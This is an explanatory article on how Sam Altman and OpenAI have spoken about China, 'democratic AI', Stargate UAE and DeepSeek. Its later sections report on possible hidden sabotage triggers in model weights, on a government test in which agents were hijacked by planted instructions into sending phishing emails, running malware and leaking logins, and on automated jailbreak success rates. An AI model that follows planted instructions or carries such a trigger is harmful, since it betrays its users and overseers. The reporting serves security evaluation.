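# Sam Altman and OpenAI on democratic AI, authoritarian AI and China

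## What did Altman say about working with China before July 2024?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI says he co-founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab with a mission to build general-purpose AI that benefits all of humanity. He also ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. Since 2023 he and OpenAI have described China both as a country whose help the world needs to make AI safe and as a rival that the United States has to beat. They talked about cooperation first, but rivalry has featured much more in OpenAI's statements since July 2024, when Altman published an op-ed in the Washington Post about a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI.

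Several terms recur in those statements. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Export controls are government limits on selling chips, models or related technology to other countries. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. PRC stands for the People's Republic of China and CCP for the Chinese Communist Party, which governs it. "Democratic AI" is OpenAI's label for AI built and governed on values it attributes to the United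 States, such as free markets and limits on state control of people. "Authoritarian AI" is its label for AI that governments or movements use to entrench their power, with China as the main example.

Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. A runaway system built in China or the United States would also threaten the other country, so each gains when the other's engineers are careful. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said in June 2023 that East and West have the same incentive to keep building AI for its benefits, but not so fast that they lose control. Science and Technology Daily took his remarks from the Wall Street Journal in *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023). In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described making much the same case in China shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi.

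Concentration of power is the risk that one person, company or country uses advanced AI to dominate the others. One side would count as success what the other fears. Better engineering does not help, since an AI that obeys its owner perfectly is a more useful tool for domination than an unreliable one. Rivals might still agree that nobody should dominate. Altman himself said in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, that concentrating AI in one company or nation would be ruinous. But each rival would have to trust the other to hold back, and a government that fears falling behind has a reason to hurry, which makes loss of control more likely.

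### The proposal for an international agency

OpenAI argued for international oversight in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), dated 22 May, less than three weeks before Altman spoke in Beijing. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. They suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

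The founders modelled that organisation on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. An international authority would oversee any AI effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, limit how widely they deployed a system, and set how securely they had to hold it. The founders thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable. They proposed that companies first adopt parts of it voluntarily and that individual countries then put it into effect. Smaller models, including open-source ones, would need no licence or audit.

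OpenAI's leaders repeated the idea that same week. In Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (2023), Altman asked for the largest systems to be treated at least "as seriously as we treat nuclear material". In Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward ‘superintelligence’* (2023), Brockman wanted an agency with insight into "super-large training runs", and wanted the policy in place before anyone had created the models it was meant for. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already called for a global conversation about how to govern AI and share its benefits. It also pointed to a clause in the company's Charter about helping other organisations with safety in the late stages of AGI development instead of racing them.

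The three founders did not mention China in the May text. They wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries. China's regulators had published draft rules for services like ChatGPT only the month before. An agency with this remit could have admitted China without asking it to change its censorship, which would have kept one of the hardest subjects out of negotiations. OpenAI's later language about democratic and authoritarian AI raises that subject again.

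Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model* found it unclear which models would fall below the proposal's threshold. The founders also did not explain what would make a reluctant government join, or what the agency could do about a country that turned its inspectors away. They did not ask anyone to stop developing superintelligence. They wrote that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

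### The Beijing address

Altman spoke by video link to the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on 10 June 2023, during a tour of more than 20 countries. He gave the opening keynote of the forum on AI safety and alignment (alignment means making AI systems do what people intend), according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* counted more than 200 scholars and practitioners at the conference, including researchers from Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic. TechHQ's *OpenAI calls for collaboration with China on AI regulations* noted that Chinese speakers came from Huawei, Baidu and iFlytek. The United States had sanctioned iFlytek in 2019, saying that it helped the Chinese government surveil Uyghurs.

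Accounts of Altman's host, BAAI, differ. *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), in the state-run Global Times, called it a "private non-profit organization". Sarah Zheng's Bloomberg article, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, reported that the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's local government support it. The programme fits Zheng's description better. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister at that ministry, gave a keynote on 9 June (translated in CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*), and a deputy mayor of Beijing also spoke at the opening. So Altman had a state-backed host, but he was speaking to an audience made up largely of researchers, not negotiating with the government.

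The public record of the address consists of press quotations and a rough outline by Synced, which prints "API" in several places where Altman must have said "AGI", but the main argument is clear. Altman predicted that within a decade AGI might surpass human experts in nearly every domain. He said this would create shared wealth and raise living standards, but only if the world managed the risk together. He cited the IAEA as an example of countries coming together to govern nuclear power. He asked for international norms, written through an inclusive process, that would put the same guardrails on AGI in every country, and for cooperation to build trust, in a verifiable way, that powerful systems were being developed safely. "I have no illusions that this will be easy," he added, in a Global Times report that the blog rightwaysuccess reposted as *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation on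 AI regulation* (2023).

Altman suggested a much more modest starting point, in which scientists would share what they learned about AGI safety with a wider group while respecting intellectual property. He cited OpenAI's own work as an example, including research on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. Researchers can do a good deal of this without a treaty, whereas uniform guardrails and verification need governments. Altman spoke about governments only in general terms. "Great powers may have their share of differences", Global Times quoted him as saying, but they had found ways to cooperate even in the most difficult times. He then cited the Chinese proverb about a journey of a thousand miles.

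Bloomberg's headline said Altman had called on China to "help shape" AI safety guidelines, and Zheng's first sentence described a key role for China in shaping the guardrails. Both are Bloomberg's paraphrases. In the direct quotation, Altman said that "China has some of the best AI talent in the world" and that, because alignment for advanced systems is difficult, "this requires the best minds from around the world". Science and Technology Daily also quotes him as saying, "I really hope Chinese AI researchers will make great contributions here." Asking a country's scientists to help solve alignment is a more limited request than inviting its government to write the rules. The headline has some basis, since an inclusive process that ends in the same guardrails for every country would have to include China. But Altman made that point about the whole world, and no published quotation shows him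 offering Beijing a special role. Tegmark told the conference that China was "uniquely positioned" and that its voice on AI regulation was really important.

Altman had made a similar point in Seoul the day before, saying that very powerful systems have a global impact and so require global cooperation, according to TechHQ. His enthusiasm for regulation had limits. In London in late May, on the same tour, he had said OpenAI might leave the European Union if its proposed AI law passed. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences told Global Times that geopolitical tension would make an international rule hard to reach, though cooperation might be possible in certain areas.

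### Brookings, May 2024

On 7 May 2024, Altman took questions from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which are recorded in full in the transcript *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024). Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, asked how US chip controls and subsidies for American chipmaking affected OpenAI's work. Altman called it a tricky balance. He said OpenAI was "very much clearly on the side of the US and our allies" but also wanted the technology to benefit all of humanity, including people living under governments it disagrees with. He said the company debated this all the time and had no answer. Asked for examples of the trade-offs, he named where to build data centres and where to refuse access to OpenAI's services.

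Altman then said he would like a "US led coalition, but a fairly broadly inclusive one", though he warned that this was his own view and not OpenAI's. He thought that reserving AI data centres for the United States would not work and that the rest of the world would resent it. In his view, countries would build their own and accept some "rules of the club" against the most catastrophic harms, as they have for nuclear material and synthetic biology. When Wirtschafter asked about China directly, Altman apologised for being the non-expert in the room but was hopeful. He said Americans would disagree with the Chinese government about many important things in AI, but both shared the goal of reducing catastrophic risk, and "we should try really hard" to agree on some of the highest-level safety issues.

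The main difference from Beijing is that Altman took a side at Brookings. He wanted the United States to lead and be "a major winner", and he worried about adversaries stealing OpenAI's work, whereas in the 2023 quotations he spoke for no country. He still wanted a safety agreement. If anything he was more direct about it in Washington, where he spoke of the Chinese government as a party to a possible agreement; in the quotations from Beijing he mentioned researchers and "great powers". The occasion may explain some of the change in tone, since export controls will come up at a foreign-policy programme and probably won't at a forum of alignment researchers. Two appearances are weak evidence that he changed his mind.

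In May 2023 OpenAI suggested computing power as a possible threshold for oversight and as something an agency could track. Altman later moved away from this position at Brookings. He said he agreed with the spirit of compute thresholds but expected that much smaller models might one day do "quite impactful things", so he preferred safety tests of what a model can do. Such tests would be harder to use in an agreement between rivals. Outsiders can estimate how many chips and how much electricity a data centre uses, but they need access to a model to test it, and neither Washington nor Beijing would readily give that access.

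### The access cut-off

In late June 2024, seven weeks after the Brookings conversation, OpenAI notified developers in China that it would tighten its blocking of access to its application programming interface (API). The API lets developers' software send requests to OpenAI's models and receive answers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Month in Review* (2024) gives the starting date as 9 July. OpenAI did not officially offer its services in mainland China or Hong Kong, but Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that developers there got around this with proxies and servers abroad. Alibaba and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers of AI models, promptly invited the affected customers to switch to their own products.

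According to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024), the measure applied not only to China but to every country that OpenAI does not support, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning because only about 5 percent of their traffic seemed to come from China or Hong Kong, and who had trouble finding out which of several projects was responsible.

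OpenAI said very little about its reason for the cut-off. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company was taking additional steps to block traffic from regions where it does not support access, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) described this as enforcement of an existing policy. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* pointed out that no government had forced the decision, and guessed that OpenAI was acting ahead of possible trouble with Washington's efforts to hold China back in AI. That is plausible, but OpenAI did not confirm it. The restriction was older than Altman's conversation at Brookings, where he had left open the question of where to refuse access, so it was not his answer to that question. In July, OpenAI changed how strictly it enforced the restriction.

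## What does OpenAI mean by democratic and authoritarian AI?

### The op-ed of July 2024

The Washington Post published Altman's op-ed *Who will control the future of AI?* on 25 July 2024, about two weeks after OpenAI tightened its blocking of Chinese developers. Altman described two possible worlds and wrote that there was "no third option". In one, the United States and its allies build AI that is open to the rest of the world and share its benefits widely. In the other, governments or movements with different values use AI to entrench and expand their power.

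Altman thought the United States was ahead in AI but might not stay ahead, because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. China had said it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. He predicted that if such governments took the lead, they would keep a close hold on AI's benefits for science, health and education to protect their own power. He also expected them to force American and other companies to share user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, and build more advanced cyberweapons.

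Only some of these predictions depend on who leads. A government can spy on its citizens with second-best AI, but forcing foreign companies to hand over data takes more leverage, which a technological lead might provide. The prediction about hoarding has held up least well so far. Eight months later, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, described the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as "freely available" in a submission to the White House.

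The two-way choice also leaves out other possible outcomes. The lead might keep changing hands, or a company might gain power that no government can check. People might lose control of a system that an American firm built, the kind of danger Altman had discussed in Beijing a year earlier. A democratic government might use AI against its own citizens, and an authoritarian one might build on American technology, as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is now doing. When only two outcomes are considered, any American delay seems to help the authoritarian side, even a delay to make a system safer.

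Altman then named four things the United States had to get right. The first was security, to stop hackers stealing training data and model weights (a model's trained parameters). The second was infrastructure, including many more data centres and power plants, and investment in engineers and researchers. The third was what he called commercial diplomacy, for which he wanted clear rules on export controls, foreign investment, and which chips, data and code could go into data centres abroad. He expected the American lead to draw countries into a US-led coalition, and he wanted developers in those countries to have open-source models. He thought the United States would be exporting values as well as technology.

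The fourth was a new way for the world to set norms for AI, with a focus on safety and on a role for poorer countries. Altman wrote that this would require the United States "to engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". So he wanted like-minded countries to build AI together and China to take part in talks about safety. He had said something similar at Brookings eleven weeks before.

Readers of the coverage could easily have missed the op-ed's mention of talking to China. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), Altman previewed the op-ed by saying that the "small 'd' democratic" world had to win. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, began with the steps that would make democratic AI prevail, and GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* summed up the piece as a U.S. race against China and Russia. Two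 months after the op-ed, OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) reused its opening almost word for word, including the line about no third option. It now named China as the leading country on the authoritarian side and left out any mention of talking to it.

The sharpest criticism on safety came the same day, in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024). Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls but called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware". He said Altman was asking for investments that would help his own business and for no immediate regulation. He was right about regulation. OpenAI's founders had proposed an inspection agency in 2023, but by July 2024 it was "just one potential model", and Altman did not propose inspections under either of his two alternatives. The first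 was to link the AI safety institutes of countries such as Japan and Britain and set up a fund for countries that commit to "democratic AI protocols". The second was a body like ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system. China could plausibly join such a body, but the fund would exclude it unless it accepted the protocols. Altman did not explain which alternative the dialogue with China was meant to serve.

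### Three principles

OpenAI defined democratic AI in January 2025, in its Economic Blueprint for the United States. In OpenAI's *AI in America*, the company tied the term to values it said the country had always stood for, including:

- a free market with free and fair competition
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, provided that they follow common-sense safety standards and answer for it when they don't
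- preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states

This mostly describes a liberal market economy. It doesn't require elections, independent courts or a free press, and the people it holds accountable are developers and users. A lightly regulated autocracy could meet the first two principles, while a democracy whose voters chose strict rules for AI companies might struggle to. Lehane illustrated the second problem in March 2025 when he wrote that people's "freedom of intelligence" needed protection from both autocratic powers and layers of laws and bureaucracy. He complained of 781 AI-related bills in America's elected state legislatures and asked for federal law to override state rules on the security of frontier models.

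The distinction rests mainly on the third principle, which is also the best case for OpenAI's language. When one party controls the courts, the press and the licensing of AI models, people have few ways to discover or resist abuse. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". OpenAI counted more than 230 Chinese language models in 2024, of which the government had approved more than 180 for public use. In the same paper it listed "Safe City" projects, in which Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua and others use AI for traffic, law enforcement and other city services. In 2019 the US sanctioned Hikvision and Dahua, along with iFlytek, over the surveillance of Uyghurs. OpenAI did not mention these sanctions, although they are much stronger evidence for its case than the efficiency of city services.

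These facts concern what a state does with AI and who can stop it. The same model could serve a police force under judicial oversight in one country and one without it in another. If so, "democratic" describes the system of government around the technology, and the third principle has to apply to Washington as well as Beijing. Kahn (2026) reported on an early test of this in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, a rival that wanted guarantees against the use of its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Altman admitted that the optics weren't good.

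In its 2026 principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI ruled out support for mass domestic surveillance. It defined this to include "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, which leaves a government some room to authorise its own. But the company also filled much of the gap in the earlier definition by writing that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and by offering to help courts, lawmakers and auditors oversee that use.

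### The $175 billion

OpenAI used competition with China to argue for investment. It claimed twice in the Blueprint that about $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI and would flow to China-backed projects if the United States did not attract it.

The number comes from *Infrastructure is Destiny*. According to a footnote, it is the total held by infrastructure funds that invest in energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities. A contributor to The Hill described it as an outside estimate made for OpenAI. AI is not one of the categories, and the total would include funds that plan to buy wind farms or phone networks. Some of the money is still relevant, since AI needs a lot of electricity and some telecommunications investors also buy data centres. OpenAI's *Comments to the NTIA on data center growth, resilience, and security*, a submission to a US telecommunications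 agency, had correctly called the money "global infrastructure funds", but the Blueprint described it as "awaiting investment in AI projects". By March 2025 Lehane was writing of "hundreds of billions of dollars" for AI infrastructure, without giving a source.

A fund manager who turns down an American data centre can buy a solar farm in Spain or a power grid in Australia, or wait. Waiting is common. *Infrastructure in 2025* (2025), from Preqin, one of the data providers OpenAI's footnote cites, put the uninvested capital of all infrastructure funds at $333.9 billion at the end of 2024. Managers had called on investors for only $92.9 billion in the twelve months to that September. OpenAI gave no figures for how much private money of this kind had ever gone to China-backed projects. Its own list of Chinese projects consists largely of state programmes, such as eleven nuclear reactors costing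 at least 220 billion yuan ($31 billion).

The amount is also small next to OpenAI's plans. The company estimated that a single data-centre campus drawing 5 gigawatts (GW) of power would take $100 billion of investment, so $175 billion would not pay for two. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) put Stargate, the company's American data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank, at $500 billion. InvestmentNews' *Infrastructure fundraising roars back as data centers, energy transition reset investor priorities* (2026) later reported that infrastructure funds were seeking $474 billion worldwide, with data centres among the main attractions for investors.

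It is easier to defend the more modest claim that governments may well buy AI infrastructure from Chinese companies if they cannot get it from American ones. OpenAI cited 155 AI-related projects in 64 countries that China had supported between 2000 and 2017. That is a reason to offer those governments something better, but it has little to do with where pension funds and other investors put their money.

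### Three tiers of countries

In the Blueprint, OpenAI wanted the government to let companies share frontier models with allies and partners, and to limit exports to "adversary nations" that might misuse the models or take the intellectual property. It also proposed a US-led international coalition to work towards shared safety standards. China appears in the document as a competitor with no part in setting those standards.

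Lehane turned this into a detailed scheme in March 2025. He started from the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued that January to sort countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips. Borrowing terms from marketing, he defined the "total addressable market" as the whole world except China and its few allies, and the "serviceable" part as the countries that would prefer to build on "democratic rails". He wanted the government to win over as many of these countries as possible and so enlarge the top tier.

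| Tier | Countries | Treatment under OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| I | US allies, and other countries that commit to democratic AI principles and are unlikely to let chips leak | No national cap on computing power; security rules, which could include a ban on Chinese-made equipment such as Huawei's AI chips |
| II | Countries with a history of letting American chips or technology reach Tier III | Advanced chips under stricter controls; help with moving up to Tier I |
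| III | China, a small group of countries aligned with the CCP, and countries under a US arms embargo | No access to "democratic AI systems"; strict controls on advanced chips |

The tiers depend less on political systems than the terms "democratic" and "authoritarian" suggest. Tier II countries differ from Tier I countries mainly in having a record of leaking technology. US allies belong in Tier I whatever their form of government, and other countries can join by promising to deploy AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens". Lehane did not say who would check the promise, and his tiers leave out countries that make no such promise, have no record of leaks and are not close to China. The Trump administration rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025, before it was due to take effect, so nobody has had to apply these tests.

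### Stargate UAE

OpenAI meanwhile began to choose its own partners. On 7 May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, with a first goal of ten projects (OpenAI, 2025). The company offered governments help building data centres at home, a ChatGPT customised for their citizens and a joint fund for start-ups. In return, the governments would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI presented the offer as a clear alternative to authoritarian AI that rulers would use "to consolidate power". It also had a commercial reason. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) pointed out that expansion abroad would be one key to making the company's huge investments pay off.

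The first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies. The Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from ‘OpenAI for countries’* noted that Freedom House, which rates political freedom around the world, classes the country as "Not Free", with a score of 18 out of 100. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* nevertheless described the programme as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". OpenAI planned a 1 GW computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 and four other firms, and expected the first 200 MW in 2026. The UAE would also make ChatGPT available nationwide and invest in Stargate sites in the United States. The cluster is part of a planned 5 GW campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States.

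G42 is close to the state. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. The third principle is hard to apply here, because OpenAI promised to help prevent governments from using AI to amass control, and its partner's chairman is in charge of national security for a government that voters cannot remove. According to *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities* (Schwartz, 2025), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described the division of labour with partner countries at a conference in Malaysia: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." In Abu Dhabi, that would leave the ruling family to make most of the decisions about how the technology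 is used.

Critics in Washington worried more about China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said nobody had explained how the Emiratis and Saudis would keep American chips from the CCP. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* reported that G42 once held stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. It also reported that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its missiles. If that is true and the technology was American, the UAE would belong in Tier II of OpenAI's scheme, where it could still have bought advanced chips, but under stricter controls.

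OpenAI defended the Gulf deals on security and strategic grounds. On security, it promised that nobody would gain access to its models or systems without its direct approval and that it would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it. It said it might keep some models out of certain places, and it was also working with the US officials who oversee export controls. These are relevant answers to Schumer's question, but outsiders cannot easily check them. Altman told David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that the deals were "an extremely smart thing" and that he was sorry "naive people" were giving Sacks grief, as quoted in TechSpot's *Sam Altman defends Trump's AI chip deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia*.

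The strategic argument is that a country which can't build on American AI will build on Chinese AI. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that turning away willing partners through "the narrow lens of the democracy-versus-autocracy framework" would create a vacuum for China to fill. This is probably the best argument for Stargate UAE, but it sets aside the distinction OpenAI used to sell the programme and makes a country's alignment the test instead. OpenAI partly acknowledged this in its 2026 principles, where it conceded that some important partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It added that strategic alignment should not be decisive by itself and that it would also consider human rights and oversight. Those principles apply to national security and law enforcement, so they do not directly govern a civilian data centre.

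ChatGPT's answers in the UAE are a more concrete test. In The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, a critic asked whether a customised ChatGPT would discuss dissent and criticism of the government the same way in every market. Albergotti reported in February 2026 that OpenAI and G42 were building a version for the Emirati government that would accommodate the country's "political outlook, and speech restrictions". A person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The ordinary ChatGPT would stay available and would tell users when local law restricted an answer.

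On the same day, OpenAI published its rules for local versions in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It will not let anyone, anywhere, use its models for persecution or mass surveillance. In products that it provides directly to consumers, localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts, and ChatGPT must flag anything it omits for legal reasons. Telling users that an answer has been censored is better than hiding it, and better than what an authoritarian government would choose for itself. The weakness is that the rules on balance and disclosure are written for consumer products, so they may not cover a version for officials, which is the version in which the monarchy reportedly wants its own line.

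The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, said the UAE was revising its plans for the 5 GW campus after the Iran war, though in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* said the first 200 megawatts were still expected to operate in 2026. OpenAI's financial ties to Abu Dhabi have grown closer. MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reported new agreements with the Abu Dhabi government and said that funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or end a national security partnership if a partner keeps acting against its principles, but in Abu Dhabi it would have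 to use that right against some of its own investors.

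## Was OpenAI right to call DeepSeek state-controlled?

DeepSeek is an AI developer in Hangzhou whose parent company is High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering), and let anyone download the weights. R1 rivalled some of the best American models, and its release shook stock markets and worried officials in Washington.

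About seven weeks later, on 13 March, Lehane sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration was preparing. He wrote that R1 was at best on a par with several American models, but that it showed the American lead to be narrow and shrinking. A single paragraph of his submission contains six claims about DeepSeek:

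- the Chinese state subsidises it
- the state controls it
- Chinese law obliges it to hand over user data on demand
- it uses that data to train more capable systems for the CCP
- the CCP could force it to manipulate its models to cause harm
- its models more willingly give instructions for crimes such as identity fraud

Lehane linked to one outside source in this passage, a blog post by the networking company Cisco, and it is relevant only to the last claim. In its web summary of the proposals, OpenAI (2025) did not name DeepSeek.

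### Subsidy and control

Lehane gave no programme, agency or amount for the subsidy. Elsewhere in the submission he mentioned China's "concerted state support for critical industries", which makes some help plausible. Huot-Marchand (2025) also called the company state-subsidized in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. Neither showed that DeepSeek had received any money.

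Calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" looks wrong if the term refers to ownership. Futurism's *Controlled Opposition* described DeepSeek as privately owned and saw no indication that the CCP owned or controlled it, although the government now guards the company closely as a matter of national security. If the term means that officials direct the company's work, there is little public evidence for it. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government ordered it. The Chinese military uses DeepSeek in its healthcare system, according to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a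 hawkish Washington think tank. But having a military customer does not make a company state-owned, and OpenAI also works for the Pentagon.

The state does control what DeepSeek's public chatbot may say, through the rules on "core socialist values" that also apply to other Chinese services. Lehane could justifiably have called DeepSeek a private company that cannot refuse the party. But that is true of every AI developer in China, and "state-controlled" suggests something particular to DeepSeek.

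### User data

Lehane did not cite a Chinese law, but he was right that the duty exists. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. American companies also have to give the authorities data when they receive a lawful order, but they can challenge the order before an independent judge, which a Chinese company can't do.

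The most detailed official accusation about data came a month after OpenAI's submission, in the House Select Committee on China's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025). The committee found that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated a Chinese military company. Its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), went further and said the data goes to the CCP. The finding is about where the data goes and whose equipment carries it, not whether officials have ever asked for it or read it.

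There is less support for the claim that DeepSeek uses this data to train systems for the CCP. None of the four findings in the committee's summary covers it. AI companies commonly train on their users' conversations, and OpenAI does so by default with consumer ChatGPT accounts. The serious part of the accusation is therefore that the training is "for the CCP's use", and Lehane offered nothing to support that.

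These worries all concern DeepSeek's own app and API, which run on the company's servers. The weights are a large file of numbers that people can download and run with their own software, so their questions and the model's answers don't have to reach DeepSeek. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, found it unclear whether OpenAI meant the API, the open models or both, and noted that the open models have no mechanism for passing on user data. Lehane listed "freely available" among the reasons why DeepSeek threatens privacy. He had a point about the app, which costs nothing to use, but he was wrong about the weights, because their free availability lets users avoid DeepSeek's servers.

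### Censorship in the weights

Running the model at home does not remove its political slant. The best evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of using the company's API. Any censorship CAISI measured therefore came from the weights, not from a filter in the app.

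Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions and counted how often they repeated inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. But Ticong reported that DeepSeek's V3.1 matched CCP talking points in only 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. In December 2025 CAISI found that R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, though it used a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable. R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. China Media Project (2025) had reached a similar view of the model six months earlier, using data from the non-profit SpeechMap, and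 described template answers on sensitive subjects that read like official statements.

The House committee's much higher figure, reported in Taipei Times (2025), was that DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85 percent of responses. This presumably refers to politically sensitive questions, since nobody has a motive to censor most of what people ask a chatbot. It also covers a service that filters its answers automatically, in addition to any bias in the model. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and found bias beyond politics, in cultural and lifestyle content, particularly in R1. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reported that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the state's "information guidance", so on this point OpenAI's warning does apply to the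 open weights.

Lehane's worry was more specific. He wrote about critical infrastructure and manipulation that causes harm, which suggests sabotage, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model write faulty code. CAISI's published findings on DeepSeek include no such trigger, but this is weak reassurance because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never set it off. That risk makes it reasonable to keep a model out of a power grid, but this is a precaution against what the CCP might do, and it would apply equally to a Chinese company with no subsidy.

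CAISI did find a more ordinary reason for caution, a security weakness that anyone could exploit, including criminals with no link to the Chinese government. It tested how easily attackers could hijack agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, by planting malicious instructions in the data they process. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

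### Harmful instructions

The one outside source in Lehane's passage was Cisco's test of jailbreaking, which means using tricks to get past a model's refusals. Cisco ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm against several models, using 50 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours. SecurityWeek reported that the algorithm succeeded on every prompt with R1 and on 26 percent with OpenAI's o1.

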